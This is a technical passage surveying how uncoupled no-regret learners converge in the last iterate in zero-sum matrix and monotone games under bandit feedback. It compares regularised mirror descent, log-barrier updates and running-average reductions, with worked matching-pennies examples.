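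The standard lower bound for bandits prevents a faster rate. Zhang obtains it from games in which all columns are identical, so only the row player's choice matters. The gap is then the best action's payoff minus the mean payoff of the row player's strategy. With $d$ actions, no algorithm can bring the expected gap below the order of $\sqrt{d/t}$ in all such games. Because the gap is linear in the row player's strategy, the gap of the expected strategies equals the expected gap, and the same lower bound applies to both.

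The published rate for expected strategies is slower, at $t^{-1/6}$, though it applies to a different setting, namely games over general convex sets with value bandit feedback. Maiti and colleagues attribute this rate to Dong and colleagues.

### Learners with optimal regret

The lower bound limits the speed of convergence. The impossibility theorem of Muthukumar and colleagues, for two-by-two games whose only equilibrium is fully mixed, rules out almost-sure convergence at any speed, even though the players see every action the opponent draws. It makes three assumptions about each player:

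- Its regret is at most of order $\sqrt t$ against every possible sequence of opponent actions.
- Its strategy depends only on the round number and on how often the opponent has used each action so far. It ignores the order of those actions and its own past draws.
- In any given round, its probability of an action only rises or only falls as the opponent's frequency of action 1 increases. The direction may change from round to round.

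The proof assumes that both players' strategies converge and derives a contradiction. If the column player's strategy approaches a mixed equilibrium, its actions stay random. By a version of the central limit theorem for dependent draws, the observed frequency of an action then differs from the average of the column player's strategies by an amount of order $1/\sqrt t$. That average is within order $1/\sqrt t$ of the equilibrium because both players have low regret. So the observed frequency exceeds its equilibrium value by any chosen multiple of $1/\sqrt t$ with a probability that does not vanish. As in the earlier fair-coin example, optimal regret forces the row player to react to such deviations, which contradicts the assumption that the strategies converge.

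In that example, the expected gap does not tend to zero either. The theorem for two learners rules out only almost-sure convergence, so their expected gap might still tend to zero.

Muthukumar and colleagues' simulations suggest that it does not. They ran matching pennies for 100 million rounds with multiplicative weights, its optimistic version and a method with a log-barrier regulariser. With a step size of $1/\sqrt t$, all three were rarely close to the equilibrium. With a step size of $t^{-0.7}$, which gives worse regret, the swings became much smaller but continued. The theorem does not cover this slower schedule, and Muthukumar and colleagues leave open whether learners with worse regret can converge. They also conjecture that the third assumption is unnecessary.

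Algorithms that do converge violate the theorem's assumptions. The 2023 algorithm of Cai and colleagues, whose runs converge almost surely, has a regret bound of order $t^{7/8}$ against arbitrary opponents, well above $\sqrt t$. The algorithm of Hait and colleagues estimates the payoff matrix from the observed actions, then solves the estimated game with a regulariser. Its strategies depend on the estimated payoffs, so if an action happens to be played more often than expected, that alone does not make the best reply to it more attractive.

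## Regularised mirror descent, from bounds in expectation to bounds on one run

Players who see each other's actions can estimate the payoff matrix directly, as in the algorithm of Hait and colleagues. Most convergent methods for players who see only their own payoffs instead estimate the losses of the actions that a player did not take. They also add a regulariser, a reward for mixing that gives the game a single equilibrium and pulls the players towards it. The players keep the regulariser weak, or weaken it over time, so that the regularised game's equilibrium has a small gap in the original game. Whether the guarantee covers one run or only an average over runs depends largely on how the proof handles the noise in the estimates.

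The algorithms use losses between 0 and 1. If the row player's payoff in a round is $r$, its loss is $(1-r)/2$ and the column player's loss is $(1+r)/2$. This halves every gap, so the largest possible gap in this section is 1.

### Estimates with the right mean and unbounded variance

Suppose a player with strategy $x_t$ draws action $a_t$ and suffers loss $\ell_t$. In terms of losses, the estimate that Exp3 uses for each action $a$ is

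$$\hat\ell_t(a)=\frac{\ell_t}{x_t(a)}\ \text{ if } a=a_t,\qquad \hat\ell_t(a)=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

The player draws $a$ with probability $x_t(a)$, which cancels the division, so the mean of the estimate is the true mean loss of $a$. But the mean of its square is the mean of $\ell_t^2$ for that action, divided by $x_t(a)$, so it grows without limit as $x_t(a)$ approaches zero. For example, if a player of matching pennies shows tails 1% of the time against an opponent who mixes evenly, the estimated loss of tails is 100 in 0.5% of rounds and zero in the rest. Its mean is the correct 0.5, but its standard deviation is about 7.

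Mirror descent turns these estimates into a new strategy by solving

$$x_{t+1}=\arg\min_x\big\{\eta_t\langle\hat\ell_t,x\rangle+D_\Psi(x,x_t)\big\},$$

where $\eta_t$ is the step size and $D_\Psi(x,x')=\Psi(x)-\Psi(x')-\langle\nabla\Psi(x'),x-x'\rangle$ is the Bregman divergence, a measure of distance derived from a convex function $\Psi$. If $\Psi$ is the negative of the entropy, $D_\Psi$ is the relative entropy and the update is multiplicative weights.

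In the analysis of multiplicative weights, the noise of one round adds a term of order $\eta_t^2$ times

$$\sum_a x_t(a)\,\hat\ell_t(a)^2=\frac{\ell_t^2}{x_t(a_t)} .$$

In the example this is 100 when the player draws tails and loses. But its mean is at most the number of actions, because the player rarely draws an action with a small probability. A proof that takes the mean of both sides can therefore ignore how small the probabilities are, while one about a single run has to account for the rounds in which the term is large.

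### A regulariser and its equilibrium

Let $L$ be the matrix of the row player's losses and let $H(x)=-\sum_a x(a)\ln x(a)$ be the entropy, which is largest when $x$ is uniform. In the regularised game the row player minimises $x^\top Ly-\tau H(x)$ and the column player maximises $x^\top Ly+\tau H(y)$. For every $\tau>0$ this game has exactly one equilibrium, $z^\tau=(x^\tau,y^\tau)$.

A player who deviates from $z^\tau$ gains nothing in the regularised game, so any gain in the original game comes with an equal or greater loss of entropy reward. If both players have $d$ actions, each can lose at most $\tau\ln d$ of this reward, so the gap of $z^\tau$ in the original game is at most $2\tau\ln d$.

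In continuous time without noise, the relative entropy from the players' strategies to $z^\tau$ shrinks at a rate of at least $\tau$ times its current size. In matching pennies, the strategies therefore spiral inward instead of following the closed loops of multiplicative weights. A larger $\tau$ gives faster convergence, but to an equilibrium with a larger gap.

Write $z_t=(x_t,y_t)$. Since losses lie between 0 and 1, the gap cannot change by more than the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. In every run,

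$$\mathrm{Gap}(z_t)\le 2\tau\ln d+\|z_t-z^\tau\|_1 .$$

By this inequality, the expected gap is small if the mean distance to $z^\tau$ is small. The relative entropy bounds the square of the distance, so a bound on the mean relative entropy even bounds the $L^2$ norm of the gap.

### Capped estimates and a weakening regulariser

The 2023 algorithm of Cai and colleagues was the first with a proven last-iterate rate under sampled bandit feedback. Apart from a rule that keeps every probability above $1/(dt^2)$, its update is

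$$x_{t+1}(a)\ \propto\ x_t(a)^{1-\eta_t\epsilon_t}\exp\!\Big(-\eta_t\,\frac{\ell_t\,\mathbf 1[a=a_t]}{x_t(a)+\beta_t}\Big),$$

$$\eta_t=t^{-5/8},\qquad \beta_t=t^{-3/8},\qquad \epsilon_t=t^{-1/8}.$$

The exponent $1-\eta_t\epsilon_t$ comes from the entropy regulariser, whose strength is $\epsilon_t$, and moves the probabilities slightly closer together in every round. The added $\beta_t$ is implicit exploration, which Exp3-IX also uses. It caps the estimated loss at $1/\beta_t$ and makes rarely played actions look better than they are, so the player tries them more often.

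After a million rounds, the cap is about 178 and the regulariser's strength is still 0.18. The strength falls to 0.01 only after $10^{16}$ rounds. Unlike earlier methods based on entropy, this one doesn't require the players to tell each other the entropy of their strategies.

The proof follows the relative entropy $K_t$ between the current strategies and the equilibrium of the current regularised game. In outline,

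$$K_{t+1}\le(1-\eta_t\epsilon_t)K_t+\text{step noise}+\text{estimation error}+v_t .$$

The last term, $v_t$, appears because the target moves as the regulariser weakens. It is of order $1/t$ up to logarithms. With probability at least $1-O(\delta)$, $K_t$ is of order $t^{-1/4}$ up to logarithms at every round. $\sqrt{K_t}$ has the same order as $\epsilon_t$, and the gap is of order $t^{-1/8}$.

A rough calculation explains the exponents. The pull towards the target removes a share $\eta_t\epsilon_t=t^{-3/4}$ of the error per round, so errors accumulate over about $t^{3/4}$ rounds. The target moves by $1/t$ per round, which adds up to $t^{-1/4}$ over that period. The bias from the cap is of order $\eta_t\beta_t=1/t$ per round and adds up to the same amount. A single estimate at the cap can also shift the log-probability of an action by $\eta_t/\beta_t=t^{-1/4}$. Lowering the cap would reduce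 these shifts but increase the bias.

For a bound in expectation, Cai and colleagues obtain the faster rate $t^{-1/6}$. The same calculation gives this rate if the estimates are unbiased, since their errors then have mean zero and the cap is unnecessary. Only the step noise, of order $\eta_t^2$, and the movement of the target remain. After accumulating, they contribute

$$\frac{\eta_t}{\epsilon_t}+\frac{1}{t\,\eta_t\epsilon_t}.$$

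With $\eta_t=t^{-1/2}$ and $\epsilon_t=t^{-1/6}$, both terms are $t^{-1/3}$, and their square root, $t^{-1/6}$, matches $\epsilon_t$. By this reasoning, the two rates require different parameters, so players must choose between them. Because the argument bounds the mean of a squared distance, the faster rate holds for the $L^2$ norm as well as the expected gap, and Fiegel and colleagues list it that way in their 2025 comparison.

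By Markov's inequality, the $L^2$ bound implies that, at any given round, the bound $10\,t^{-1/6}$ holds for 99% of runs. Ignoring other constants and logarithms, this bound is smaller than $t^{-1/8}$ only after $10^{24}$ rounds.

Cai and colleagues also extend the method to Markov games, in which the players' actions determine both the losses and the next state of the game. Each player runs a copy of the algorithm in every state and adds an estimate of future losses to the observed loss. Suppose the expected time to reach any state from any other is bounded, whatever fixed strategies the players use. Then the last iterate converges at rate $t^{-1/(9+\varepsilon)}$ for any $\varepsilon>0$. Without this assumption, the guarantee covers only the average gap over the states visited so far, at rate $t^{-1/10}$, with each gap calculated as if both players would play optimally from the next state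 on.

### A fixed regulariser for a known horizon

Uncoupled Regularized EXP3, from the 2025 paper by Fiegel and colleagues, keeps $\tau$ fixed and uses the unbiased estimate without a cap. Each round has two steps:

1. The player shrinks its previous strategy towards the even mixture by raising each probability to the power $1-\tau\eta_t$ and rescaling. It draws its action from the result, $x_t$.
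2. It multiplies each probability in $x_t$ by $e^{-\eta_t\hat\ell_t(a)}$ and rescales. This gives the strategy from which the next round starts.

The step size is $\eta_t=2/(\tau(t+1))$. Suppose $\tau=0.17$ and a player of matching pennies starts round 99 with probability 0.9 on heads. The first step lowers this probability to 0.896. If the player then draws heads and loses, the second step lowers it to 0.883. If the player instead draws tails, the rarer action, and loses, the estimated loss of tails is 9.6 and the second step raises the probability of heads to 0.964, a change several times as large.

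For $d$ actions per player, taking means gives the recursion

$$\mathbb E[K_{t+1}]\le\Big(1-\frac{2}{t+1}\Big)\mathbb E[K_t]+\frac{4d}{\tau^2(t+1)^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb E[K_t]\le\frac{4d}{\tau^2t}.$$

Here $K_t$ is the relative entropy between $z^\tau$ and the strategies at the start of round $t$. Their distance to $z^\tau$ is therefore of order $1/(\tau\sqrt t)$, while the gap of $z^\tau$ is of order $\tau$. For a chosen horizon $T$, setting $\tau\approx T^{-1/4}$ balances the two and gives an $L^2$ rate of $T^{-1/4}$, which matches the lower bound.

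With two actions per player, the explicit bound on the $L^2$ norm is about $7.1\,T^{-1/4}$. It drops below 1, the largest possible gap, after about 2,500 rounds and reaches 0.1 after about 25 million. The explicit bound for Simultaneous Explore or Exploit becomes informative only after millions of times as many rounds.

The players must know the horizon $T$ in advance because $\tau$ depends on it. At an earlier round $t$, the guarantee is only of order $T^{1/4}/\sqrt t$. For $T=10^8$ and ignoring constants, this is 0.1 after a million rounds, whereas an anytime bound of $t^{-1/4}$ would be 0.03. If play continues past the horizon, the players keep approaching $z^\tau$, whose gap does not shrink.

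Fiegel and colleagues could not prove that letting $\tau$ decrease like $t^{-1/4}$ solves the problem. The target then moves as well, and it may approach an equilibrium of the original game too slowly if that equilibrium leaves some action unused. In the recursion, the pull removes a fraction $2/(t+1)$ of the error per round. If the best available bound on the target's movement adds a term of order $1/t$, as in the analysis of Cai and colleagues, the bound on the error no longer tends to zero.

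Their alternative is a gradual version of the doubling trick. When a block of rounds with a new horizon $T_i$ begins, the players use the new copy of the algorithm with a small probability and the old copy otherwise. After $s$ rounds of use, the new copy has a mean squared gap of order $\sqrt{T_i}/s$. To keep its contribution to the overall mean square at the order of $1/\sqrt{T_i}$, ignoring logarithms, the probability of using it must be proportional to $s/T_i$. Because $s$ grows at a rate equal to this probability, both grow exponentially.

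In the tenth block, which has 327,680 rounds, the probability starts near 1 in 328,000 and reaches 1 after about a third of the block. This schedule restores the $t^{-1/4}$ rate in the $L^2$ norm at every round, up to logarithmic factors, but the players again need a shared random number to switch together. As with Simultaneous Explore or Exploit, the guarantee does not ensure that a single run converges.

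### A regulariser that bounds the noise in every run

The 2026 method of Fiegel and colleagues replaces the entropy with the log-barrier, $\Psi(x)=-\sum_a\ln x(a)$. The update then acts on the reciprocals of the probabilities:

$$\frac{1}{x_{t+1}(a)}=\frac{1-\eta_t\tau_t}{x_t(a)}+\eta_t\hat\ell_t(a)+\lambda_t .$$

The number $\lambda_t$ is the same for all actions and makes the probabilities sum to one. The step size $\eta_t$ shrinks like $t^{-3/4}$ and the regulariser's strength $\tau_t$ like $t^{-1/4}$, apart from a logarithm that depends on the permitted failure probability $\delta$.

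For the drawn action, $\hat\ell_t(a)$ is $\ell_t/x_t(a)$, so the loss multiplies the reciprocal of the action's probability by at most $1+\eta_t$ before rescaling, however small the probability is. Under multiplicative weights, the same loss multiplies the probability by $e^{-\eta_t\ell_t/x_t(a)}$, which can be arbitrarily close to zero. The table compares the two regularisers. Its third and fourth rows concern one player, and its last two rows are examples with two actions.

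| | Entropy | Log-barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Squared size of the estimate | $\sum_a x(a)\hat\ell(a)^2$ | $\sum_a x(a)^2\hat\ell(a)^2$ |
| Its value in one round | $\ell_t^2/x_t(a_t)$ | $\ell_t^2$ |
| Upper limit in every run | None | 1 |
| Upper limit on the mean | $d$ | 1 |
| A probability of 0.01 after that action loses, with $\eta=0.05$ | 0.00007 | 0.0095 |
| Probability of an action whose loss is 0.5 higher, at the regularised optimum with $\tau=0.1$ | 0.7% | 16% |

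The weights in the first row, which multiply the squared estimates, are the inverse of each regulariser's curvature. In the direction of action $a$, the curvature is $1/x(a)$ for the entropy and $1/x(a)^2$ for the log-barrier. With the log-barrier, the weight $x(a)^2$ cancels the division by $x(a)^2$ in the squared estimate, so the noise is bounded in the weighted norm in every run. The paper calls this norm local because its weights depend on the current strategy.

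The last row shows the drawback of the log-barrier, which keeps bad actions in use much longer. Its effect on the gap is also proportional to the number of actions rather than to the logarithm of that number.

Another change is that the proof tracks how far the players' current strategies are from satisfying the conditions for a regularised equilibrium, rather than their distance to the moving equilibrium itself. At the regularised equilibrium, a player's mean losses $m_a$, adjusted for the regulariser, are equal across actions, which means there is a constant $c$ with $x(a)(m_a-c)=\tau$ for every $a$. Let the imbalance be the square root of the sum of squared deviations from these equations over both players' actions, with each player's $c$ chosen to make it as small as possible.

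A short argument connects this to the gap. If the imbalance is at most $\tau$, every $x(a)(m_a-c)$ lies between 0 and $2\tau$. No action then has a mean loss below $c$, so the most that the player could gain by switching is

$$\sum_a x(a)m_a-\min_a m_a\ \le\ \sum_a x(a)(m_a-c)\ \le\ 2\tau d .$$

Adding the column player's part gives a gap of at most $4\tau d$ when both players have $d$ actions. The argument does not depend on where the regularised equilibrium is. When $\tau$ changes, the imbalance changes by at most the change in $\tau$ times $\sqrt{2d}$, even if the equilibrium moves a lot. This removes the obstacle that required Uncoupled Regularized EXP3 to keep its regulariser constant.

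The squared imbalance $U_t$ follows a recursion of the form

$$U_{t+1}=\Big(1-\frac1t\Big)U_t+b_t+W_t,\qquad b_t\le t^{-3/2},\qquad W_t^2\le\tfrac12\,t^{-3/2}U_t ,$$

where $W_t$ is noise with mean zero and the proof shifts the round numbers by a constant. If $U_t$ is of order $t^{-1/2}$, the noise in one round is of order $1/t$, and over $t$ rounds it typically adds up to order $t^{-1/2}$. The bound on $W_t$ has to hold in every run, and the log-barrier supplies it.

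Fiegel and colleagues show that, as long as the bound has not yet failed, the expected value of $e^{\sqrt t\,U_t}/t$ at the next round, given the past, is at most its current value. Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality from one round to the whole run, then limits the probability that this quantity ever exceeds $1/\delta$, so the proof does not have to divide $\delta$ among the rounds. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is of order $t^{-1/4}$ at every round, up to logarithms.

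The players must choose $\delta$ in advance, but they don't need a shared random number or a known horizon. Fiegel and colleagues do not compute the constants, which they expect to be large in theory but reasonable in practice. They also leave open whether another regulariser could adapt to an unknown horizon, perhaps without the high-probability guarantee. The same rate holds in extensive-form games, where players make several moves in turn with incomplete information, as in poker, but each update then has to go through the player's whole decision tree, which can be very slow.

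### Ellipsoidal estimates under value feedback

Under value feedback, no single action produces the observed cost, so these estimates do not apply. *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback*, by Dong and colleagues, estimates the slope of the cost by playing a random point near the current strategy $x_t$. The method applies to any number of players who choose points in convex sets, with costs $c$ between 0 and 1. With $z_t$ drawn uniformly from the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, each player plays

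$$\hat x_t=x_t+\delta_tM_tz_t\qquad\text{and estimates}\qquad \hat g_t=\frac{d}{\delta_t}\,c(\hat x_t)\,M_t^{-1}z_t .$$

Here $\delta_t$ is a scale between 0 and 1, not a failure probability. The matrix $M_t$ turns the sphere into an ellipsoid that fits inside the player's set:

$$M_t=\big(\nabla^2h(x_t)+\eta_t(t+1)\nabla^2p(x_t)\big)^{-1/2}.$$

The function $h$ is a self-concordant barrier, a smooth function that rises to infinity at the edge of the set and whose curvature does not change too abruptly. The second regulariser, $p$, pulls the strategies towards equilibrium.

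In matching pennies, write the row player's strategy as a number $a=2p_{\text{heads}}-1$ between −1 and 1, and take $h(a)=-\ln(1-a)-\ln(1+a)$. At $a=0.9$ with $\delta_t=1$, and ignoring the second regulariser, the player tries 0.8 or just under 1, each with probability one half. If it tries the higher point, the estimated slope is about ten times the observed cost. If it tries the lower point, the estimate is minus ten times the cost. The mean of the two is the exact slope, because the cost is linear in $a$. Nearer the edge, the trial points move closer together and the estimates become larger. The full update is

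$$x_{t+1}=\arg\min_x\big\{\eta_t\langle x,\hat g_t\rangle+\eta_t\kappa(t+1)D_p(x,x_t)+D_h(x,x_t)\big\}.$$

The factor $t+1$ makes the player's strategy change more slowly as time passes. The constant $\kappa$ reflects the curvature of the costs, since the method requires $c-\kappa p$ to be convex.

Dong and colleagues prove that in monotone games, the mean of the divergence $D_p(x^*,x_T)$ from an equilibrium $x^*$ is of order $T^{-1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. A game is monotone if the players' cost gradients satisfy $\langle F(z)-F(z'),z-z'\rangle\ge0$ for all pairs of strategy profiles $z$ and $z'$. All zero-sum matrix games are monotone. In strongly monotone games, where this inner product is at least a fixed positive multiple of the squared distance between $z$ and $z'$, the rate is $T^{-1/2}$.

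Both theorems bound the mean of a distance measured in each run, but this distance, $D_p$, is useful only if $p$ is curved. For the cost $x^2$, the paper suggests $p(x)=x$, which makes $D_p$ zero between any two points, so the bound gives no information. The same happens in a matrix game, because each player's cost is linear in its own strategy and so every permitted $p$ is linear.

For strongly monotone games there is also a high-probability version at a single round, but its printed proof appears to have a gap. The proof bounds the squared length of $\hat g_t$ by a quantity that shrinks as $t$ grows, although by definition this length can grow and is unbounded near the edge of the set. The local norm $\|M_t\hat g_t\|$ is at most $d/\delta_t$ in every run, much as for the log-barrier. But the proof also requires a bound on the product of the noise with $x^*-x_t$, which the local norm does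 not provide near the edge. This product has mean zero apart from a small bias, so the bounds in expectation are unaffected.

### Which guarantee the proof for linear games supports

For games with linear costs, Dong and colleagues add $\tau p$ to each cost, with a strongly convex $p$ and $\tau=T^{-1/6}$ for a known horizon $T$. Their theorem bounds

$$\mathbb E\big[\langle F(z_T),z_T-z^*\rangle\big]$$

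by order $T^{-1/6}$, up to logarithms. In a zero-sum game this is the comparison with a fixed equilibrium, which in matching pennies is zero for every pair of strategies. As stated, the theorem therefore does not even imply an expected-strategy guarantee.

The proof supports more than the statement. It first bounds the mean of $D_p(z^\tau,z_T)$, where $z^\tau$ is again the equilibrium of the regularised game, by order $1/(\tau\sqrt T)$. It then passes to the original game by splitting the comparison into parts. Replacing $z^*$ with an arbitrary rival $z'$ gives

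$$\begin{aligned}\langle F(z_T),z_T-z'\rangle={}&\langle F(z_T),z_T-z^\tau\rangle+\langle F(z_T)-F(z^\tau),z^\tau-z'\rangle\\&+\langle F(z^\tau)+\tau\nabla p(z^\tau),z^\tau-z'\rangle-\tau\langle\nabla p(z^\tau),z^\tau-z'\rangle .\end{aligned}$$

The first two terms are at most a constant times $\|z_T-z^\tau\|$. The third is never positive, because $z^\tau$ is an equilibrium of the regularised game. The last is at most a constant times $\tau$. None of these bounds depends on $z^*$, so they hold for all rivals at once, including rivals chosen after seeing the run.

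In a zero-sum matrix game, the largest value of the left-hand side over all $z'$ is the gap. Taking this maximum in each run before averaging yields

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{Gap}(z_T)]\ \le\ C\Big(\tau+\frac{1}{\sqrt\tau\,T^{1/4}}\Big)$$

up to logarithms, and both terms equal $T^{-1/6}$ for the chosen $\tau$. The proof therefore supports an expected-gap guarantee at a known horizon. It needs one correction to the algorithm, since the printed update for linear costs uses only the estimated gradient of $c$. The argument requires the gradient of $\tau p$ as well, because a penalty for leaving the previous point does not by itself pull the players towards $z^\tau$.

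Maiti and colleagues later classified this result as an expected-strategy guarantee, which is stronger than the theorem as stated but weaker than what its proof supports. The 2025 paper by Fiegel and colleagues lists it as a high-probability rate of $T^{-1/8}$ for the gap, which they derive from a rate of $T^{-1/4}$ for the relative entropy. The high-probability label may come from a remark by Dong and colleagues that a rate of $T^{-1/4}$ holds with high probability, but that remark concerns strongly monotone games, and no matrix game is strongly monotone. For the linear case, the summary table by Dong and colleagues gives a rate of $T^{-1/6}$ in expectation.

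### Convergence with probability one in strictly monotone games

Earlier work on value feedback proved that runs converge without bounding how fast. Bravo, Leslie and Mertikopoulos (2018), in *Bandit Learning in Concave N-Person Games*, consider games in which each player's payoff is concave in its own action. The payoff gradients $v_i$ must change smoothly and satisfy, for some positive weights $w_i$ and any two different action profiles $a$ and $b$,

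$$\sum_i w_i\,(b_i-a_i)^\top\big(v_i(b)-v_i(a)\big)<0 .$$

This condition, diagonal strict concavity, ensures that the equilibrium is unique. It holds, for example, in the standard model of Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls linearly with total output.

Their players also perturb their actions to estimate a slope, but in a ball of radius $\delta_n$ at round $n$ instead of an ellipsoid. To stay inside the set, they first move slightly towards a fixed interior point. The step sizes $\gamma_n$ and the radii must both tend to zero and satisfy

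$$\sum_n\gamma_n=\infty,\qquad \sum_n\gamma_n\delta_n<\infty,\qquad \sum_n\frac{\gamma_n^2}{\delta_n^2}<\infty .$$

The first sum lets the players move as far as they need to. The second limits the total bias from measuring slopes over a ball, and the third limits the total variance of the noise. With $\gamma_n=1/n$ and $\delta_n=n^{-1/3}$, the terms of both finite sums are $n^{-4/3}$. Since the accumulated noise converges in almost every run, the pull towards equilibrium eventually dominates. Bravo and colleagues prove that the actions played, including the perturbations, converge to the equilibrium with probability one.

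The theorem gives no rate. For strongly monotone games, a separate result bounds the mean squared distance to equilibrium by a term of order $n^{-1/3}$. The paper left open whether such a rate holds with high probability.

Matrix games fail the condition. If only one player's strategy changes, that player's payoff gradient stays the same, so the sum is zero instead of negative. This can be easy to miss because Bravo and colleagues use "monotone" for the strict condition, while Dong and colleagues use it for the weak one, which matrix games satisfy.

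Two related results have the same ambiguity. Bravo and colleagues report that Mertikopoulos and Zhou proved convergence of the actual sequence of play in variationally stable games, a class that contains all strictly monotone games. The players use dual averaging, which adds up past gradients, and observe gradients instead of payoffs. Dong and colleagues list this result under monotone games with noisy gradients, and a result by Tatarenko and Kamgarpour (2019) under monotone games with bandit feedback. They describe both only as "asymptotic", which could mean convergence with probability one or convergence in probability.

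Players of a matrix game can still use the theorem of Bravo and colleagues if they accept a small permanent error. Suppose each player subtracts $\frac{\tau}{2}\|x\|^2$ from its observed payoff, where $x$ is its own strategy. With equal weights, the sum in the condition becomes $-\tau$ times the squared distance between the two strategy profiles, so the regularised game satisfies the condition. The run then converges to the equilibrium of the regularised game with probability one. The gap of that equilibrium in the original game is at most $\tau$, by the same argument as for the entropy.

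## Playing a running average to control one run

In every run, the average iterates of two no-regret learners approach equilibrium, but the learners usually do not play those averages. In the 2025 paper by Cai and colleagues, each player plays the average of an algorithm's past outputs, so the average iterate becomes the last iterate. This is difficult because changing what the players play also changes the payoffs that the algorithm learns from.

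### The reduction

Each player runs an inner algorithm, such as multiplicative weights, with outputs $\tilde x_t$ and $\tilde y_t$ that nobody plays. In round $t$, the players use the averages $\bar x_t$ and $\bar y_t$ of the outputs so far. Under gradient feedback, the row player then observes $A\bar y_t$, but its inner algorithm needs $A\tilde y_t$. Because payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, the player can recover this vector by subtraction:

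$$A\tilde y_t=t\,A\bar y_t-(t-1)\,A\bar y_{t-1}.$$

In matching pennies, suppose the column player's inner algorithm outputs a probability of heads of 0.9 in round 1 and 0.3 in round 2. The column player plays 0.9 in round 1 and the average, 0.6, in round 2, so heads earns the row player 0.8 and then 0.2. From these payoffs the row player computes $2\times0.2-0.8=-0.4$, which is what heads would have earned against 0.3.

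The inner algorithms therefore receive the same payoffs and produce the same outputs as if they played each other directly. By the regret identity for averages, the gap of the strategies in use is now the sum of the inner algorithms' regrets divided by $t$. The inner strategies may cycle forever, but the players don't play them, so an opponent cannot exploit them.

Cai and colleagues apply the reduction to optimistic multiplicative weights. The last iterate of this algorithm can converge arbitrarily slowly when it is played directly, even in games with few actions, but the two players' regrets add up to at most a constant. With two actions per player and payoffs between −1 and 1, the running averages have a gap of at most about $5.5/t$ at every round $t$. The bound grows logarithmically with the number of actions, whereas the bounds for earlier methods with a $1/t$ rate grew polynomially.

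Both players have to use the reduction. If the column player does something else, the row player's subtraction no longer gives the payoffs against an inner strategy. Cai and colleagues suggest that a player monitor its own regret and switch to a standard no-regret algorithm if it exceeds the order of $\log T$, which cannot happen when both players follow the method. The reduction also fails for curved payoffs, and players still have to average strategies.

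### Estimation phases under sampled feedback

Subtraction amplifies noise. If the estimates of $A\bar y_t$ and $A\bar y_{t-1}$ have independent errors of size $\sigma$, the recovered vector has an error of about $\sqrt2\,t\sigma$. At round 100, errors of 0.01 in the estimates produce an error of about 1.4 in the recovered vector, which is larger than any payoff.

In the version for sampled bandit feedback, the players therefore keep their strategies fixed during long phases and update them only between phases. With $d$ actions per player, phase $t$ lasts $d\ln(1/\delta)\,t^4$ rounds. Each player mixes its running average, with weight $1-1/t$, and the uniform strategy, with weight $1/t$. It estimates each action's payoff by the mean payoff it received when it played that action.

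The uniform part ensures that a player draws each action at least about $\ln(1/\delta)\,t^3$ times. The estimates then have errors of order $t^{-3/2}$, which the subtraction amplifies to order $t^{-1/2}$. The opponent's uniform part also affects the estimates, but its weight is chosen so that multiplying by $t$ in one phase and by $t-1$ in the phase before gives a total weight of 1 in both. The subtraction therefore cancels it, leaving only a bias of order $1/t$.

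In phase $t$ the gap is of order $1/t$, up to logarithmic factors, and the phase ends after about $t^5$ rounds in total. The gap at round $k$ is therefore of order $k^{-1/5}$, and with high probability this holds at all rounds simultaneously. With two actions per player and $\delta=0.01$, the players are still in phase 14 after a million rounds and have updated their strategies only 13 times.

Cai and colleagues also tried combining payoff estimation with an accelerated gradient method that has a $1/t$ rate under gradient feedback, but they could not get a rate better than $k^{-1/8}$. The analysis of that method requires a measure of progress to improve at every step, so each estimation error carries over into later steps. The guarantee for running averages depends only on the total regret.

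The exponent of 1/5 is worse than the 1/4 of log-barrier mirror descent, but the bounds also depend on the number of actions, $d$. Zhang worked out the constants that Fiegel and colleagues had left implicit and obtained a bound of order $d^2t^{-1/4}$ for the log-barrier method, compared with $d^{1/5}t^{-1/5}$ for the running average. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the log-barrier bound is smaller only after $d^{36}$ rounds, or $10^{36}$ rounds for ten actions. Both are upper bounds, so they do not establish which method is faster in a given game.

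### Convex strategy sets and value feedback

Maiti and colleagues adapted the reduction to games in which the players choose points $x$ and $y$ from convex sets of dimensions $n$ and $m$ and observe only the number $x^\top Ay$. Each player has to learn its whole payoff vector. The row player has to learn its vector, $A\bar y_t$, from the payoffs of points near $\bar x_t$, because points farther away might be exploitable.

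In phase $t$, the row player proceeds as follows, and the column player does the same with its own set:

1. It computes the average $\bar x_t$ of its inner outputs so far and keeps it fixed for $t^3\ln(8t^2/\delta)$ rounds.
2. In each round it tosses a fair coin. It plays either $\bar x_t$ or the slightly displaced point $(1-\lambda_t)\bar x_t+\lambda_t z$, where $\lambda_t=t^{-2}$ and $z$ is a random choice from a fixed list of $n$ points in its set.
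3. At the end of the phase, it pairs rounds at the average with displaced rounds. From each pair it estimates the payoff of $z$, and it combines these estimates by least squares into an estimate $\hat\theta_t$ of the payoff vector.
4. It passes $\hat u_t=t\hat\theta_t-(t-1)\hat\theta_{t-1}$ to its inner algorithm, which returns $\tilde x_{t+1}$.

The $n$ listed points must be chosen so that every point in the set is a linear combination of them whose squared coefficients sum to at most $2n$. Small errors at the listed points then cannot become very large elsewhere in the set.

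If $r$ is the payoff in a round at the average and $r'$ the payoff in a displaced round, the estimated payoff of $z$ is

$$\frac{r'-(1-\lambda_t)\,r}{\lambda_t}.$$

Subtracting $(1-\lambda_t)r$ removes the contribution of $\bar x_t$, and dividing by $\lambda_t$ restores the payoff of $z$ to full size. The result would be exactly $z^\top Ay$ if the column player used the same $y$ in both rounds, but the column player is also tossing a coin, so $y$ may differ between them.

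Matching pennies can be written as $ab$, with $a$ and $b$ between −1 and 1. In phase 10, $\lambda_t=0.01$. If the averages are $\bar a=0.2$ and $\bar b=0.5$ and both players displace towards 1, the row player plays 0.2 or 0.208, and the column player plays 0.5 or 0.505.

| Column player when the row player is at its average | Column player when the row player is displaced | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|
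| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.604 |
| 0.505 | 0.5 | 0.401 |
| 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.505 |

The four cases are equally likely, and their mean is 0.5025, exactly the payoff of $a=1$ against the column player's mean strategy. The individual estimates are off by up to about 0.1. A smaller $\lambda_t$ would barely change these errors, because it shrinks the column player's displacement as well as the row player's. The noise in $r'-(1-\lambda_t)r$ is proportional to $\lambda_t$, so dividing by $\lambda_t$ leaves noise whose size does not depend on $\lambda_t$.

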